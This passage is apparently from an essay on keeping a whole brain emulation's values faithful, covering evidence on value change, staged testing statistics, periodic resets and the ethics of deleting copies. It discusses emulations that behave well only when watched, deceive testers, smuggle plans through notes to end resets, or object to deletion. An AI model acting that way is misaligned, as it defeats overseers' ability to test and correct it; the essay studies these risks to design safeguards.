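*The role of social cognition in decision making* compares the dilemmas with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, at their own expense, so it would be too simple to conclude that the damage makes people cold. The game involved real money but the dilemmas were imaginary, so nobody knows what the patients would do if they faced one in real life.

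Other injuries have different effects. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, refused more often than other people to harm one person for the sake of several. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* cites some studies in which other patients gave the usual verdicts but less mature reasons for them. Operators should therefore ask Marta's emulation to explain its verdicts and compare the explanations with those she gave before the scan.

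A lesion destroys a whole region, which is a much cruder change than a slightly wrong rule, and the patients' values before the injury are usually unknown. The evidence therefore cannot show how an emulation would go wrong. But it does weaken the premise that signalling is robust, at least for values, because people who can still think and speak after losing brain tissue may want different things than they did before.

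### Drugs that change what people choose

Dopamine agonists fit the 2026 argument better. Doctors prescribe these drugs, which imitate dopamine, for the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) followed patients who were no more than five years into the disease when the study began. The study included 411 patients, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*.

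About 46% developed at least one such disorder within five years. Corvol and colleagues found the disorders 4.23 times as common among patients who had ever taken an agonist, although the interval runs from 1.78 to 10.09. The disorders were more common with higher doses and with longer treatment, and they gradually cleared up after patients stopped the drug. The review *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* reports that agonists bias learning from rewards, much as the faulty rule does in the betting example.

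Other studies give lower figures. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, used one item from a standard rating scale and found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not on them. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, reports disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. Both studies assessed patients at one point in time, whereas the 46% counts everyone who developed a disorder over five years, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

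None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, and Parkinson's disease itself damages the dopamine system. In the Spanish study, patients with the disorders were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality beforehand. People who take similar drugs for restless legs or pituitary disorders would make a useful comparison. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) is a review that includes them.

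Gradual recovery is hard to interpret. If the drug had only altered signalling, patients might have recovered as soon as it left their bodies, and if it had taught them a lasting love of gambling, stopping the drug might not have helped. Their recovery could involve both a change in signalling and some relearning. It is also debatable whether their values changed. A woman who gambles compulsively and is ashamed of it may still hold every principle she held before. If Marta's emulation had this fault, an interview about its principles might not reveal it, so the operators would have to watch what the emulation did with its money.

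A study of serotonin provides better controlled evidence. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts serotonin signalling. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Each volunteer made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks to either themselves or an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out, so any of them might have counted.

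The researchers summarised each person's choices with a harm aversion parameter, κ. Leaving out their adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of accepting Δm more money and Δs more shocks is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. Setting ΔV to zero gives the least money a person would accept for one more shock, κ/(1 − κ), which rises steeply as κ approaches 1.

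Volunteers on the placebo wanted an average of 44p for each shock to the stranger and 35p for each shock to themselves. Those on citalopram wanted 73p and 60p, about 70% more in both cases, although their pain thresholds were the same. In a second study with 86 volunteers, a drug that raises dopamine reduced people's usual tendency to spare the stranger more than themselves, but this effect was weaker.

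If Marta's emulation is more reluctant to hurt strangers than Marta is, the operator has to count the change as an error, even though many people would welcome a drug that had the same effect. The operator might easily overlook this error because it looks like an improvement.

We can't tell from one dose what years of exposure would do. But the effect appeared within hours, probably too soon for new learning to explain much of it. This suggests that a signalling error could change values even without plasticity. The comparison with long-term drug use is therefore useful but too narrow, and operators need to check an emulation's values on the first day as well as years later.

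### Changes that families notice

Deep brain stimulation is harder to learn from. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver regular pulses to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and some patients or their relatives report a change of personality afterwards. Researchers dispute how often the stimulation is the cause, because the disease also progresses and doctors often reduce dopamine drugs after the operation. The cause of a slow change in an emulation would be similarly hard to identify, because its surroundings, work and learning rules would all differ from Marta's.

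Frontotemporal dementia can change how people behave before it does much harm to their memory, and families sometimes say that the patient has become a different person. Tests detect some of these changes. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients were more willing than other people to endorse personal harm in dilemmas that most people find easy, and this willingness was associated with grey matter volume in ventromedial areas. But the disease damages more than moral judgement, and relatives cannot tell from their impressions alone whether a patient's values have changed or the patient has lost tact or self-control.

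Marta's brother could still be a valuable witness. If he knew he was talking to a copy, he might find it strange whatever it said, or miss his sister so badly that he overlooked its faults. Operators could reduce both biases by having him exchange messages with the emulation and with a language model trained on Marta's interviews, without telling him which was which. If he could not tell them apart, his approval of the emulation would be weak evidence that its values matched hers.

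### Comparing the emulation with the record

The first check should cover minutes and hours. Operators would give the emulation the sealed questions they prepared before the scan, along with choices that have real consequences, and compare its answers with Marta's own range. A version of the shock experiment would suit this well. If Marta had priced a shock to a stranger at about 44p at every sitting and her emulation wanted 73p, that would be clear evidence of a change that ordinary conversation might never reveal.

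It would help to run the test once with the long-term connections frozen and once with plasticity switched on. A frozen copy cannot keep track of a long session, so operators would have to restart it after every few questions. If the frozen copy's answers were wrong, they should suspect the scan or the signalling rules. If the errors appeared only with plasticity switched on, the learning rules would be the more likely cause.

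The second check puts copies of the emulation into staged situations. One copy might find money that nobody would miss, and another might have to choose between keeping a promise to her brother and helping strangers in an emergency. Others might be given what looks like a chance to copy themselves in secret. The pre-scan record will not cover all of these situations, so operators would have to rely partly on predictions that people who knew Marta wrote down while she was alive.

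Rare faults require a great many trials. If a changed value shows in a fraction p of situations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small. The last column of the table assumes that each trial lasts an hour at human speed and costs $40,000, the middle estimate from 2026.

| How often the change shows | Trials needed | Cost |
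|---|---|---|
| 1 situation in 10 | 29 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 50 (2%) | 149 | $6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $120 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $1.2 billion |

Running the emulation at five times human speed would cut these costs to a fifth. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 situations might still matter. If 1,000 copies each made ten relevant choices a day, the fault would appear about once a day.

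The trials must also be independent, and staged situations seldom are. Suppose operators write 15 stories and run ten variations of each, and results within a story have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the 150 trials by 1 + 9 × 0.5, a standard correction, leaves the equivalent of about 27 independent trials. If the emulation passed them all, the operators could be 95% confident only that the fault shows in fewer than about one situation in ten. Starting identical copies in the same situation adds even less evidence, because they would tend to do the same thing.

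The table also assumes that testers recognise every fault they see. If they miss half of the cases, a fault that shows in 2% of situations takes 299 trials to find. They could also mistake Marta's ordinary lapses for faults. If the real Marta would have broken a promise in 1% of such situations, an unchanged copy would have a 78% chance of breaking at least one in 149 trials, so a single broken promise would not prove that the copy was faulty. Operators would need a little over 500 trials to tell a person who breaks 1% of her promises from one who breaks 3%, with about a 5% risk of error either way.

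### Testing again after the emulation has learned

The third check repeats the first two after the emulation has had time to learn. The Parkinson's figures show that a short trial could be badly misleading. If 46% of patients develop a disorder over five years at a steady rate, only about 1% do so in the first month. Researchers who watched ten patients for a month would have a 90% chance of seeing no cases, but over five years they would almost certainly see at least one. The real risk rises with the length of treatment, so the first month is probably even less informative than this calculation suggests.

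Operators would learn less from ten copies of Marta than from ten different patients. The copies would share her temperament, so if she was susceptible to a fault, most of them might develop it, and if she wasn't, perhaps none would. Longer tests would usually be more useful than tests of more copies, but they are slow and expensive. At five times human speed, a subjective year costs about $70 million on the 2026 estimate. Running one copy for the sixty subjective years in the earlier example would cost about $4.2 billion and take twelve calendar years.

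Operators would also have to decide what to compare the older copies with, since nobody can know what the biological Marta would have become. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) argues that a replica of a particular person's mind would develop differently from the original in any case, partly because brains may depend on analog processes and random noise that a computer cannot fully reproduce. A difference after ten years is therefore not enough reason to reject the model.

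Comparing how the copies' values changed would be more informative. If ten copies had different jobs and friends and their values moved in ten different directions, experience would be a plausible explanation. If all ten became fonder of risk, operators should suspect the learning rules, although life as an emulation might make anyone fonder of risk.

### Looking inside, and deciding when to stop

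The fourth check relies on operators being able to record the activity of every neuron in an emulation, which no doctor can do with a patient. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites an experiment in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma were less willing to endorse harm, while patients with ventromedial damage endorsed it without those responses. If operators had measured Marta's responses before the scan, they could look for the same pattern in her emulation. An emulation that gave her usual verdict without her usual reaction might only be repeating a remembered principle.

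Beyond a few such signs, the recordings would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows which patterns of activity correspond to loyalty or a sense of fairness. According to the 2026 estimates, engineers can see far more of what happens inside today's language models, and the effects of changing an emulated brain would probably be harder to interpret. Internal activity is most useful for explaining a fault that behaviour has already revealed. Normal-looking activity is only weak evidence that the emulation's values are intact.

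Before any of this testing begins, operators should write down which results would stop the work. Without such a rule they will be tempted to adjust the model and try again until it passes. A build whose fault shows in 2% of situations has a 5% chance of getting through 149 trials unnoticed. If the builders work through 20 faulty builds, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

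They should therefore count every attempt and keep a fresh set of sealed tests for the final version.

A reasonable rule might stop the project if the emulation reversed a choice that Marta had made at every sitting and new copies did the same, if a copy deceived its testers, or if most copies changed in the same direction during the long trials. The rule should cover changes that the operators like, since an emulation that was kinder than Marta would also be a sign of a copying error. Someone who does not depend on the project's success should have the power to enforce the rule.

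### What passing would leave unknown

The trial results apply only to situations like the ones the operators staged, and more trials of the same kind would not find faults that appear only in other situations. A person with ventromedial damage could answer 30,000 questions about tax fraud normally, yet one question about pushing a man off a bridge might reveal the problem. A patient on dopamine agonists may show no sign of compulsive gambling until a casino opens nearby.

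The situations that matter most are the hardest to stage. Operators could simulate the power an emulation might one day have, but the simulation would need other characters, a convincing economy and years of subjective time. The operators would also have no record of how Marta behaved with that much power, because she never had it.

Marta's emulation would know that tests were likely. If she guessed that a situation was staged, she might behave well only because people were watching, as the powerful participants in Zhu and colleagues' review may have done. To learn what she would do unobserved, operators would have to convince her that nobody was watching.

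### Emma and the ethics of testing

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) use a story set in 2080 to show where that sort of deception could lead. An organisation called OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into a single emulation, Emma. She spends the equivalent of several million years in confusion before her thoughts resemble those of someone dreaming or psychotic, and it takes another million or so before they become coherent.

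OpenMind then wants to know which of Emma's final values, the things she wants for their own sake, conflict with the interests of humanity. It secretly places her in staged situations, often making her believe she has escaped into the real world. There she seems able to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she makes a choice OpenMind dislikes, its engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. Later they put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive.

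Bradley and Saad find ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for such a purpose, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, spies on and confines her. It exploits her labour, stunts her abilities and denies her any say in the rules she lives under. A developer who avoided all ten would still have to show that there were no others, including harms that humans cannot imagine because Emma's mind has become so unlike theirs. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone solves these problems, though they do not claim that doing so ethically is impossible.

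The scale of the story is far beyond what would be feasible under the 2026 estimates. One stage of Emma's training takes ten million subjective years in just under two years of real time. At five times human speed, that would require over a million emulations running at once on some 20 billion chips. But even 149 staged situations would involve several of the same wrongs, because operators would have to deceive Marta's emulation, confine it, watch it constantly and probably end some of its copies.

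The charge of brainwashing applies less clearly to Marta. OpenMind shapes Emma's goals to suit its own purposes, whereas Marta's operators would be trying to restore values she held before the scan. Correcting an error in a learning rule might be closer to medicine. But if the emulation had woken up caring more about strangers than Marta ever did, it could sincerely object to a repair that would make it care less.

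One defence that Bradley and Saad anticipate is that OpenMind could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They reply that companies would have little commercial reason to do so, and that compensation does not cancel a wrong. Having once supported a colleague's pay rise, for example, does not justify punching her. Giving pleasure to a later copy also does not benefit an earlier one that no longer exists.

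Another defence is that an unsafe emulation, or a less scrupulous company, would be worse. Bradley and Saad distrust this argument because people have often used it to excuse atrocities against outsiders, and because companies are more likely to race if they all reason this way. Those are good reasons to demand strong evidence for the defence, but they do not refute it in every case. Releasing an untested emulation could endanger a great many people, and most of that danger would remain even without a rival company. Their objection is stronger against building the emulation at all, since OpenMind created the danger it now cites as a reason to mistreat her.

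A developer might instead try to create an emulation that gladly accepts its treatment. Bradley and Saad answer that engineers could not give Emma such values from the start and would need the same objectionable training to instil them. Her consent would raise a similar problem, because she could not agree in advance to the training that taught her to agree. She also could not give informed consent while OpenMind was deceiving her about where she was.

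Marta is in a better position here, because she exists before the emulation does. She could read a description of the tests, refuse some of them and agree not to be told when the others would happen, as volunteers in some psychology experiments do. This largely answers the worry that developers have manufactured the consent. It does not settle whether she can consent on behalf of a copy that will want to go on living, and whose wishes may change during the trials meant to measure them. Operators could let each copy withdraw and pause copies instead of deleting them, but a copy can use its right to withdraw only if it knows it is in a test.

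A careful operator would begin with tests that need no deception, such as the sealed questions and the choices with real money, and would use staged situations only for faults that those tests could not detect. Staged grief would be the hardest to justify. If Marta refuses to let anyone convince a copy of her that her brother has died, the operators must either release her emulation without knowing how it would respond to his death or not build it.

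## Running emulations with saved states and resets

Suppose Marta's emulation passes every test and goes to work. It will change, because a faithful copy of a person learns from experience as the person would. The operators can't prevent this without freezing its connections, but they can limit how long any one copy runs.

### Saving, testing and starting again

In 2010 Shulman described a way to produce any number of workers with the same stable motives. Operators save an emulation's complete state when they have reason to trust it. Every copy started from that state has the same loyalties at first, so operators can learn about all the copies by studying a few. They put some through staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests, and watch the software as it runs. If the results are good, they start a new copy and give it a job. They delete it after a short time, before its values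 can change much, and start another from the saved state. The method relies on the copies agreeing to be deleted.

Short runs also make testing easier. To learn how Marta's emulation behaves after ten years of work, operators have to run a copy for ten subjective years, but an hour-long job needs only hour-long tests. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether advanced AI could keep an institution's values fixed for millions of years, gives this as one reason to reset often. Resets also stop slow damage from building up, as it did when the faulty learning rule gradually made a fair bet look attractive. They don't remove a fault already in the saved state, so every new copy will have it.

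If operators save a copy again after it has learned a longer job, the new state contains everything the copy went through while learning. Operators who keep saving the latest copy are in effect running one emulation through a long life with pauses, and they would have to test each new state as carefully as the original.

### One scientist, an hour at a time

A contributor to an online forum proposed a more extreme version as a toy model. Operators find a brilliant and deeply ethical scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and run an emulation of the scientist at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world and making it safe. After every subjective hour, they reset the emulation to its original state. Only text passes to the next run, and it could be as short as a note or as long as a library. The contributor hoped that a human would understand what people mean, which a designed AI might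 not, and that an hour would be too short for power or boredom to change the scientist's character.

At 1,000 times human speed, an hour-long run takes 3.6 seconds. A day then has room for 24,000 runs, or about 2.7 subjective years. (At five times human speed, each run would take 12 minutes, and 24,000 of them would take 200 days.)

The notes soon become a problem. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words in an hour. If each run adds 100 words, then after n runs the next copy has to read 100n words first, which leaves

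60 − 0.4n minutes

for work. This reaches zero after 150 runs, only nine minutes after the project began. By then the scientist has done about 75 hours of work and spent the rest of the time reading. Every later copy would read until its hour was up and achieve nothing.

Operators could cap the notes at 3,000 words. Each copy would then read for 12 minutes and work for 48, and a day would yield about 2.2 subjective years of work. But a copy would have to cut 100 words to add 100, so the entire text could be replaced every 30 runs. Many scientific problems need more than 3,000 words of background. An indexed library would help, although the scientist would have to know which pages to look for and might not be able to relearn a difficult proof within the hour.

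### What the notes carry across

If nothing passes between runs, operators can still use the emulated scientist for many small problems. For example, they could tell one copy that a hypothesis is true and another that it is false, then compare how they respond. But they could not get a theory that takes years to build, because work accumulates only if each copy learns something from the one before. What a copy learns this way may also change what it wants.

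If the emulated scientist concludes in run 900 that the project's sponsors mean to misuse its results, and writes this down, every later copy will start out trusting the sponsors and stop a few minutes later, after reading the note. The resets preserve her character but not her attitude to the project, and her suspicion might even be correct. She could also argue in a note that a good person in her position would deceive the operators, and she would know exactly which arguments persuade a copy of herself.

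A fresh copy reads the notes with her original values and can delete anything that seems wrong to her. This provides some of the correction towards those values that an emulation left running for years may lack, but it works only on errors she can recognise in a few minutes.

The notes could also undermine the resets themselves. One critic of the proposal pointed out that even Gandhi might come to dislike being in this position and find a clever way to pass on a plan for ending it. Suppose that one run in 100,000 leaves such a message. The chance of at least one message in a day is

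1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁴'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21%

and over ten days it is about 91%. The copy that wrote the message ends on schedule, but the message remains. Operators could read everything, but a day's notes would come to 2.4 million words. That would keep 20 people reading for eight hours each, with no time to think about what they had read.

A narrower channel would be easier to control. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about how a society of emulations might work, describes putting short-lived copies of two people into a "safe" that releases only one bit of information. One person could use it to show the other that the other would agree if given the same information. Operators could adapt this to check the notes by having a fresh copy read each new passage and answer only whether the next run should see it. A manipulative passage might still fool the copy, but the copy could not add anything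 to it.

### An hour, a week or a year

Longer runs allow more work for the same amount of reading. If the notes grow by 100 words for every hour of a run, then after 150 runs of any given length, reading them takes a whole run. By then the scientist has done about 75 runs' worth of work. The table again assumes 1,000 times human speed and, for simplicity, a scientist who never sleeps.

| Length of run | Real time per run | Runs per day | Work done before reading takes over | Real time until then |
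|---|---|---|---|---|
| an hour | 3.6 seconds | 24,000 | about 75 hours | 9 minutes |
| a week | 10 minutes | 143 | about 75 weeks | 25 hours |
| a year | 8.8 hours | 2.7 | about 75 years | 55 days |

The figures for longer runs are generous, since nobody could remember everything after months of solid reading.

An hour is unlikely to change the values of a calm, thoughtful person in quiet surroundings. Participants in the forum discussion guessed that a week would also be fairly safe, and would give the scientist a better chance of writing down everything important. Even a year might do little lasting harm, since the Dutch surveys found people's values no less similar after three years than after one, but those people were not spending the time alone, working out how to take over the world. A year is also long enough to develop a grievance about the resets, or a compulsion caused by a faulty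 learning rule. I would start with a week, and lengthen it only after copies had stayed unchanged in longer trials.

Operators could also run emulations for different lengths of time. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that when researchers must work on a subject for a long time, copies of them who have spent much less time on it could supervise them. The supervisors would have to approve every new idea or design. They might not follow all the reasoning, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

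A small community might work better than one isolated mind, because scientists depend on colleagues to see what they have missed and where their reasoning has gone wrong. Ten scientists could also divide the reading, though if each added 100 words per run, the notes would fill up just as quickly. They would hardly have time in an hour to tell each other what they had read, so a community makes more sense with runs of a week or more. Copies of Marta would share her blind spots. Different people would catch more of each other's mistakes, but they might also persuade one another, and a group could organise resistance to the resets more easily than one person.

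### Hanson's criticisms

Shulman used saved states to explain how groups of self-sacrificing copies might outcompete everyone else. Hanson disagreed with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that can stay the same while everything around it changes. Hanson argued that values in a large mind may be hard to separate from the rest of it. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

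A reset restores the whole mind, so it avoids having to separate them, but it also discards everything the copy has learned, including whatever made it better at its job. Hanson therefore expected Shulman's method to reduce innovation. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson nevertheless expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work, often on tasks that take a subjective hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from what they do.

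Others have replied that copies of someone exceptionally able could each spend a few subjective months on one field and catch up with its specialists. That might keep the method productive, but it requires runs of several months, and each newly trained specialist is another state to test.

Hanson also doubted that operators could increase loyalty without a tradeoff. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He noted that successful species and organisations achieve much stronger loyalty on small scales than on large ones, and that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits Shulman described. An emulation could agree before copying itself that the copy would start with certain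 resources, and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for them. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement.

Much of this concerns whether Shulman's groups would come to dominate the world. An operator who only wants to keep Marta's values steady does not need her copies to dominate, although competition from other lineages would threaten them if resets made them unproductive. Contracts cannot replace resets here, because holding a changed copy to its promises does not restore what the copy used to care about.

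A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* argued that shared values are not enough, since copies who all put the individual first would not sacrifice themselves for the group. If Marta objects to deletion when her state is saved, every copy started from that state will begin with the same objection.

### Whether a reset kills someone

One participant in the forum discussion thought the hourly resets amounted to mass murder. At 1,000 times human speed, the resets would end nearly nine million copies a year. Another participant found the idea hideous and would consider it only because everyone else's lives might depend on it.

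A common reply is that the copy loses only an hour of memories, much as people do after drinking too much. According to Hanson, emulations would think of a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. Shulman appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological connectedness or continuity is what matters in survival. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as between an experience and a later memory of it, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The next copy of Marta has everything the last one had except the final hour.

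The comparison with a forgotten evening isn't exact, because the person who forgot the evening did live through it, while the next copy of Marta never lived through the hour that the last copy lost. She is more like the last copy's sister, since both started from the same saved state. Shulman concedes that the survey of philosophers about teleporters asked only about descendants.

On the other hand, suppose the operators had kept the same copy running and erased every change the hour had made to her. She would then match the saved state exactly. Anyone who would accept that erasure but calls a reset murder has to explain why the method matters when the outcome is the same. The argument is weaker when many copies run at once, because they cannot all continue as the one mind that starts next.

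In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops experience and identity. But an emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup, without its latest memories, has only a "partial death", which he says does not seem as bad.

These views favour different run lengths. If every reset kills someone, operators should use year-long runs, which involve fewer than three resets a day at this speed. If a reset is a kind of forgetting, hour-long runs are better, because forgetting an hour is a small loss, while a year may include friendships and discoveries that a person would hate to lose. Operators who are unsure which view is right cannot choose a run length that satisfies both.

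Consent helps with some of this. Marta could agree to the whole plan before the scan, and her emulation could agree again just before the operators save its state. One forum participant who was willing to volunteer wanted some shorter trial runs first, and wanted to be in a good mood when the operators saved the state. This is sensible because every copy would begin in that mood. Others suggested choosing someone who shares the Buddhist understanding that the self is impermanent. Operators should be careful about this, since a person can sincerely believe it and still fear death.

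But a copy may change her mind after 50 minutes. In medicine, people can usually withdraw consent, and the copy about to end is not the Marta who agreed before the scan. If operators honour the withdrawal by letting her keep working, the resets no longer protect her values. If they ignore it, they will sometimes end someone who is begging to continue. Bradley and Saad think that acceptable AI development has to avoid both dangerous systems and the mistreatment of minds, and here avoiding one risks causing the other.

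A better arrangement would be to take a copy who objects off the job and let her live. Hanson expects retirement at very low speed to be cheap, because running costs are roughly proportional to speed. A retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed would cost a millionth as much as a worker running at a thousand times human speed. If operators retired every hour-long copy, the retired copies would cost as much as the worker after about 42 days, or after 19 years if each run lasted a week. These figures leave out the memory needed to store a million minds, which could cost far more. If only one hour-long copy in 100,000 objected, operators would have 88 a year to retire. They would also learn something from how many objected, but only if the copies knew that objecting was safe.

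Consent beforehand is necessary, but I don't think it is enough unless a copy can withdraw it. Even then, a copy that runs for 3.6 seconds of real time depends entirely on automatic systems to notice that she has changed her mind.

### Asking a stored mind

A saved state can also serve as a record. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing whole minds so that people can later ask them questions that a text can't answer. The Bible, for example, preserves only what its writers thought to write down, so nobody can find out what they would have said about technologies they never imagined. Computers can correct small errors in a stored mind by comparing several copies, and operators could keep further copies in different parts of the world, so the record could last for millions of years without changing. The essay mostly discusses designed AI, which it expects to arrive before emulation, but it applies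 the idea to both.

A saved state would let operators get the earlier person's verdict, which they need to tell growth from drift. Suppose Marta's emulation has lived for sixty years and wants to let her brother lose his house. The operators could start a fresh copy of Marta from the day after the scan, explain the situation and ask her what she thinks.

The explanation is the difficult part, because it could change her mind for the wrong reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends starting several copies, telling them about the situation in different ways, and letting them compare their conclusions. Some of them could advise on what the others should hear. The essay lists three signs that new information has changed a mind's values:

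- the better-informed mind's wishes clearly contradict principles that the original stated plainly;
- on hearing a fair summary of those wishes, the original is confident that the other has broken a rule she never wanted broken;
- the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, or on something else that the mind itself considers irrelevant.

The last of these would apply if copies of Marta who first heard about her brother's troubles sided with him, and copies who first heard about poverty sided with the older emulation. The operators would then know that the stored mind had no settled answer.

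Even a consistent verdict would need careful interpretation. The original might condemn a change that she would have welcomed after a few years of thought, or resent the older emulation as a rival for her brother's company. The essay also suggests that an institution that greatly feared drift could avoid any argument that divided its stored minds, or even halt progress in philosophy. Its values could then survive for ever even if they made no sense on reflection, and this would prevent the sort of growth that Marta might have wanted most.

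Dishonest operators could keep resetting an emulation and asking again until they got the answer they wanted. If a freshly reset Marta would approve a plan in only 5% of the ways they could present it, 14 attempts would give them a better than even chance of approval. If each attempt takes Marta an hour and she runs at 1,000 times human speed, all 14 take about 50 seconds. Someone independent should therefore log every consultation, including those in which she refuses.

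### The same tools in the hands of a ruler

Resets and stored minds preserve whatever values the saved person has. If people in a century that accepted slavery had stored their judges, those judges might still be defending slavery today, even if nobody had intended harm. A ruler who did intend harm could follow the same steps in Shulman's method but test copies for loyalty to himself instead of for Marta's values.

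In discussing why regimes have fallen, *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Many regimes fell because soldiers or security forces joined a coup or let it happen. Resets would make this less likely, because an emulated soldier who is reset every day has no time to become disillusioned.

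Hanson is less worried in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* He accepts that whoever controls the computers could read the surface of emulations' minds and end copies at will, but he doubts that this adds much power beyond hearing everything people say and controlling their news and education. Rebels could speak indirectly, and lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help them. He worries more that most emulations would live in one or a few big cities, which would make a world government easier to establish. But resets weaken his point about enforcers, since fresh copies would not have had time to take bribes or befriend the people they watch. Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, partly because they could put short-lived copies in positions of trust.

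He was responding to the writer Holden Karnofsky, who feared that governments controlling the virtual worlds of digital people could make their power permanent. Software might return an entire community to an earlier state whenever a new leader or religion became dominant. It could keep the community's research results while resetting everyone's minds, so that the regime stayed competitive. This is the Gandhi-Einstein scheme applied to people who did not volunteer for it. Emulations could perhaps escape by moving to another owner's computers. But an owner who can make unlimited copies of a compliant worker has little reason to offer anyone else good terms.

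The same methods could protect a society's ability to reconsider its choices. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. It suggests that it might be good to make a society stable against everything except changes it endorses, such as those from elections or moral reflection. Saved officials could lose their authority unless an elected body renewed it, and several independent parties could each hold part of the key needed to start a copy. Those rules would have to be in place before anyone had an army of copies, because a ruler with saved states could find one soldier willing to fire on a crowd and copy that soldier, instead of needing thousands of human soldiers to obey the order.

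## Enhancing emulations or waiting for a theory of values

Resets keep Marta's emulation much as she was, and so no more intelligent. Eventually somebody will want it to be more intelligent, perhaps because a rival's emulations are becoming more capable or because the work is too hard for an ordinary person. Operators can run it faster or make more copies without changing the mind, but to enhance it they have to alter the connections in the brain model, and Marta's values are somewhere in those same connections.

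### The dilemma of 2010

The critic in the 2010 debate argued that operators had two bad options. They could keep emulations at about ordinary human intelligence until somebody produced a theory of preference, which would define a person's exact preference and show whether a given change had altered it. Or they could enhance emulations without the theory, accept the drift in preference, and end up with what the critic called a not-quite-Friendly AI.

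As andreas pointed out, anyone who had a theory of values could build a Friendly AI directly, which would be a better use of the theory than enhancing emulations. On this view, waiting for the theory before enhancing emulations would make enhancement unnecessary, so people would be tempted to try it only while they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

That assumes both jobs need the same theory. Checking that a slightly altered Marta still wants what she wanted last week might take much less theory than writing her values into a machine from scratch, just as a clerk can compare two copies of a contract without being able to draft one. The critic expected no general procedure for matching preferences but accepted that some special cases are easy. A small enough enhancement might be one of them, although nobody has shown that any useful enhancement is an easy case.

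### Holding constant what nobody understands

People can sometimes hold something constant without understanding it, contrary to the critic's main premise. A librarian can preserve a book in a language no one reads, and a reset restores Marta's values even if nobody can explain them. But both methods work by keeping everything the same, which is impossible when enhancing an emulation.

Dog breeders are a better counterexample. They changed the size, coat and skills of their animals over many generations and kept them friendly to people without knowing any genetics. They only had to recognise a friendly dog and breed from it. Operators could do something similar by trying many alterations and keeping those that made Marta's emulation more intelligent without changing its answers to the sealed tests.

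The critic replied that rules of thumb about what people value fail in unfamiliar situations. Breeders see a dog in the situations where it will live, but a much more intelligent Marta would think of options that no tester had imagined. Suppose the original Marta would never lie to a client for money. Her enhanced emulation might see how to get the same money by telling the client only true things, ordered so that the client draws a false conclusion. Whether this breaks her principle depends on why she cared about honesty, and her old answers may not settle that.

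Brains also look hard to alter carefully. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that a change in one place can have effects anywhere. She still expected people to find improvements by trying variations, as evolution did. Operators could vary an emulation's biology or education and copy whatever worked to every available computer. But once they start editing, she said, brains "can become inhuman fast".

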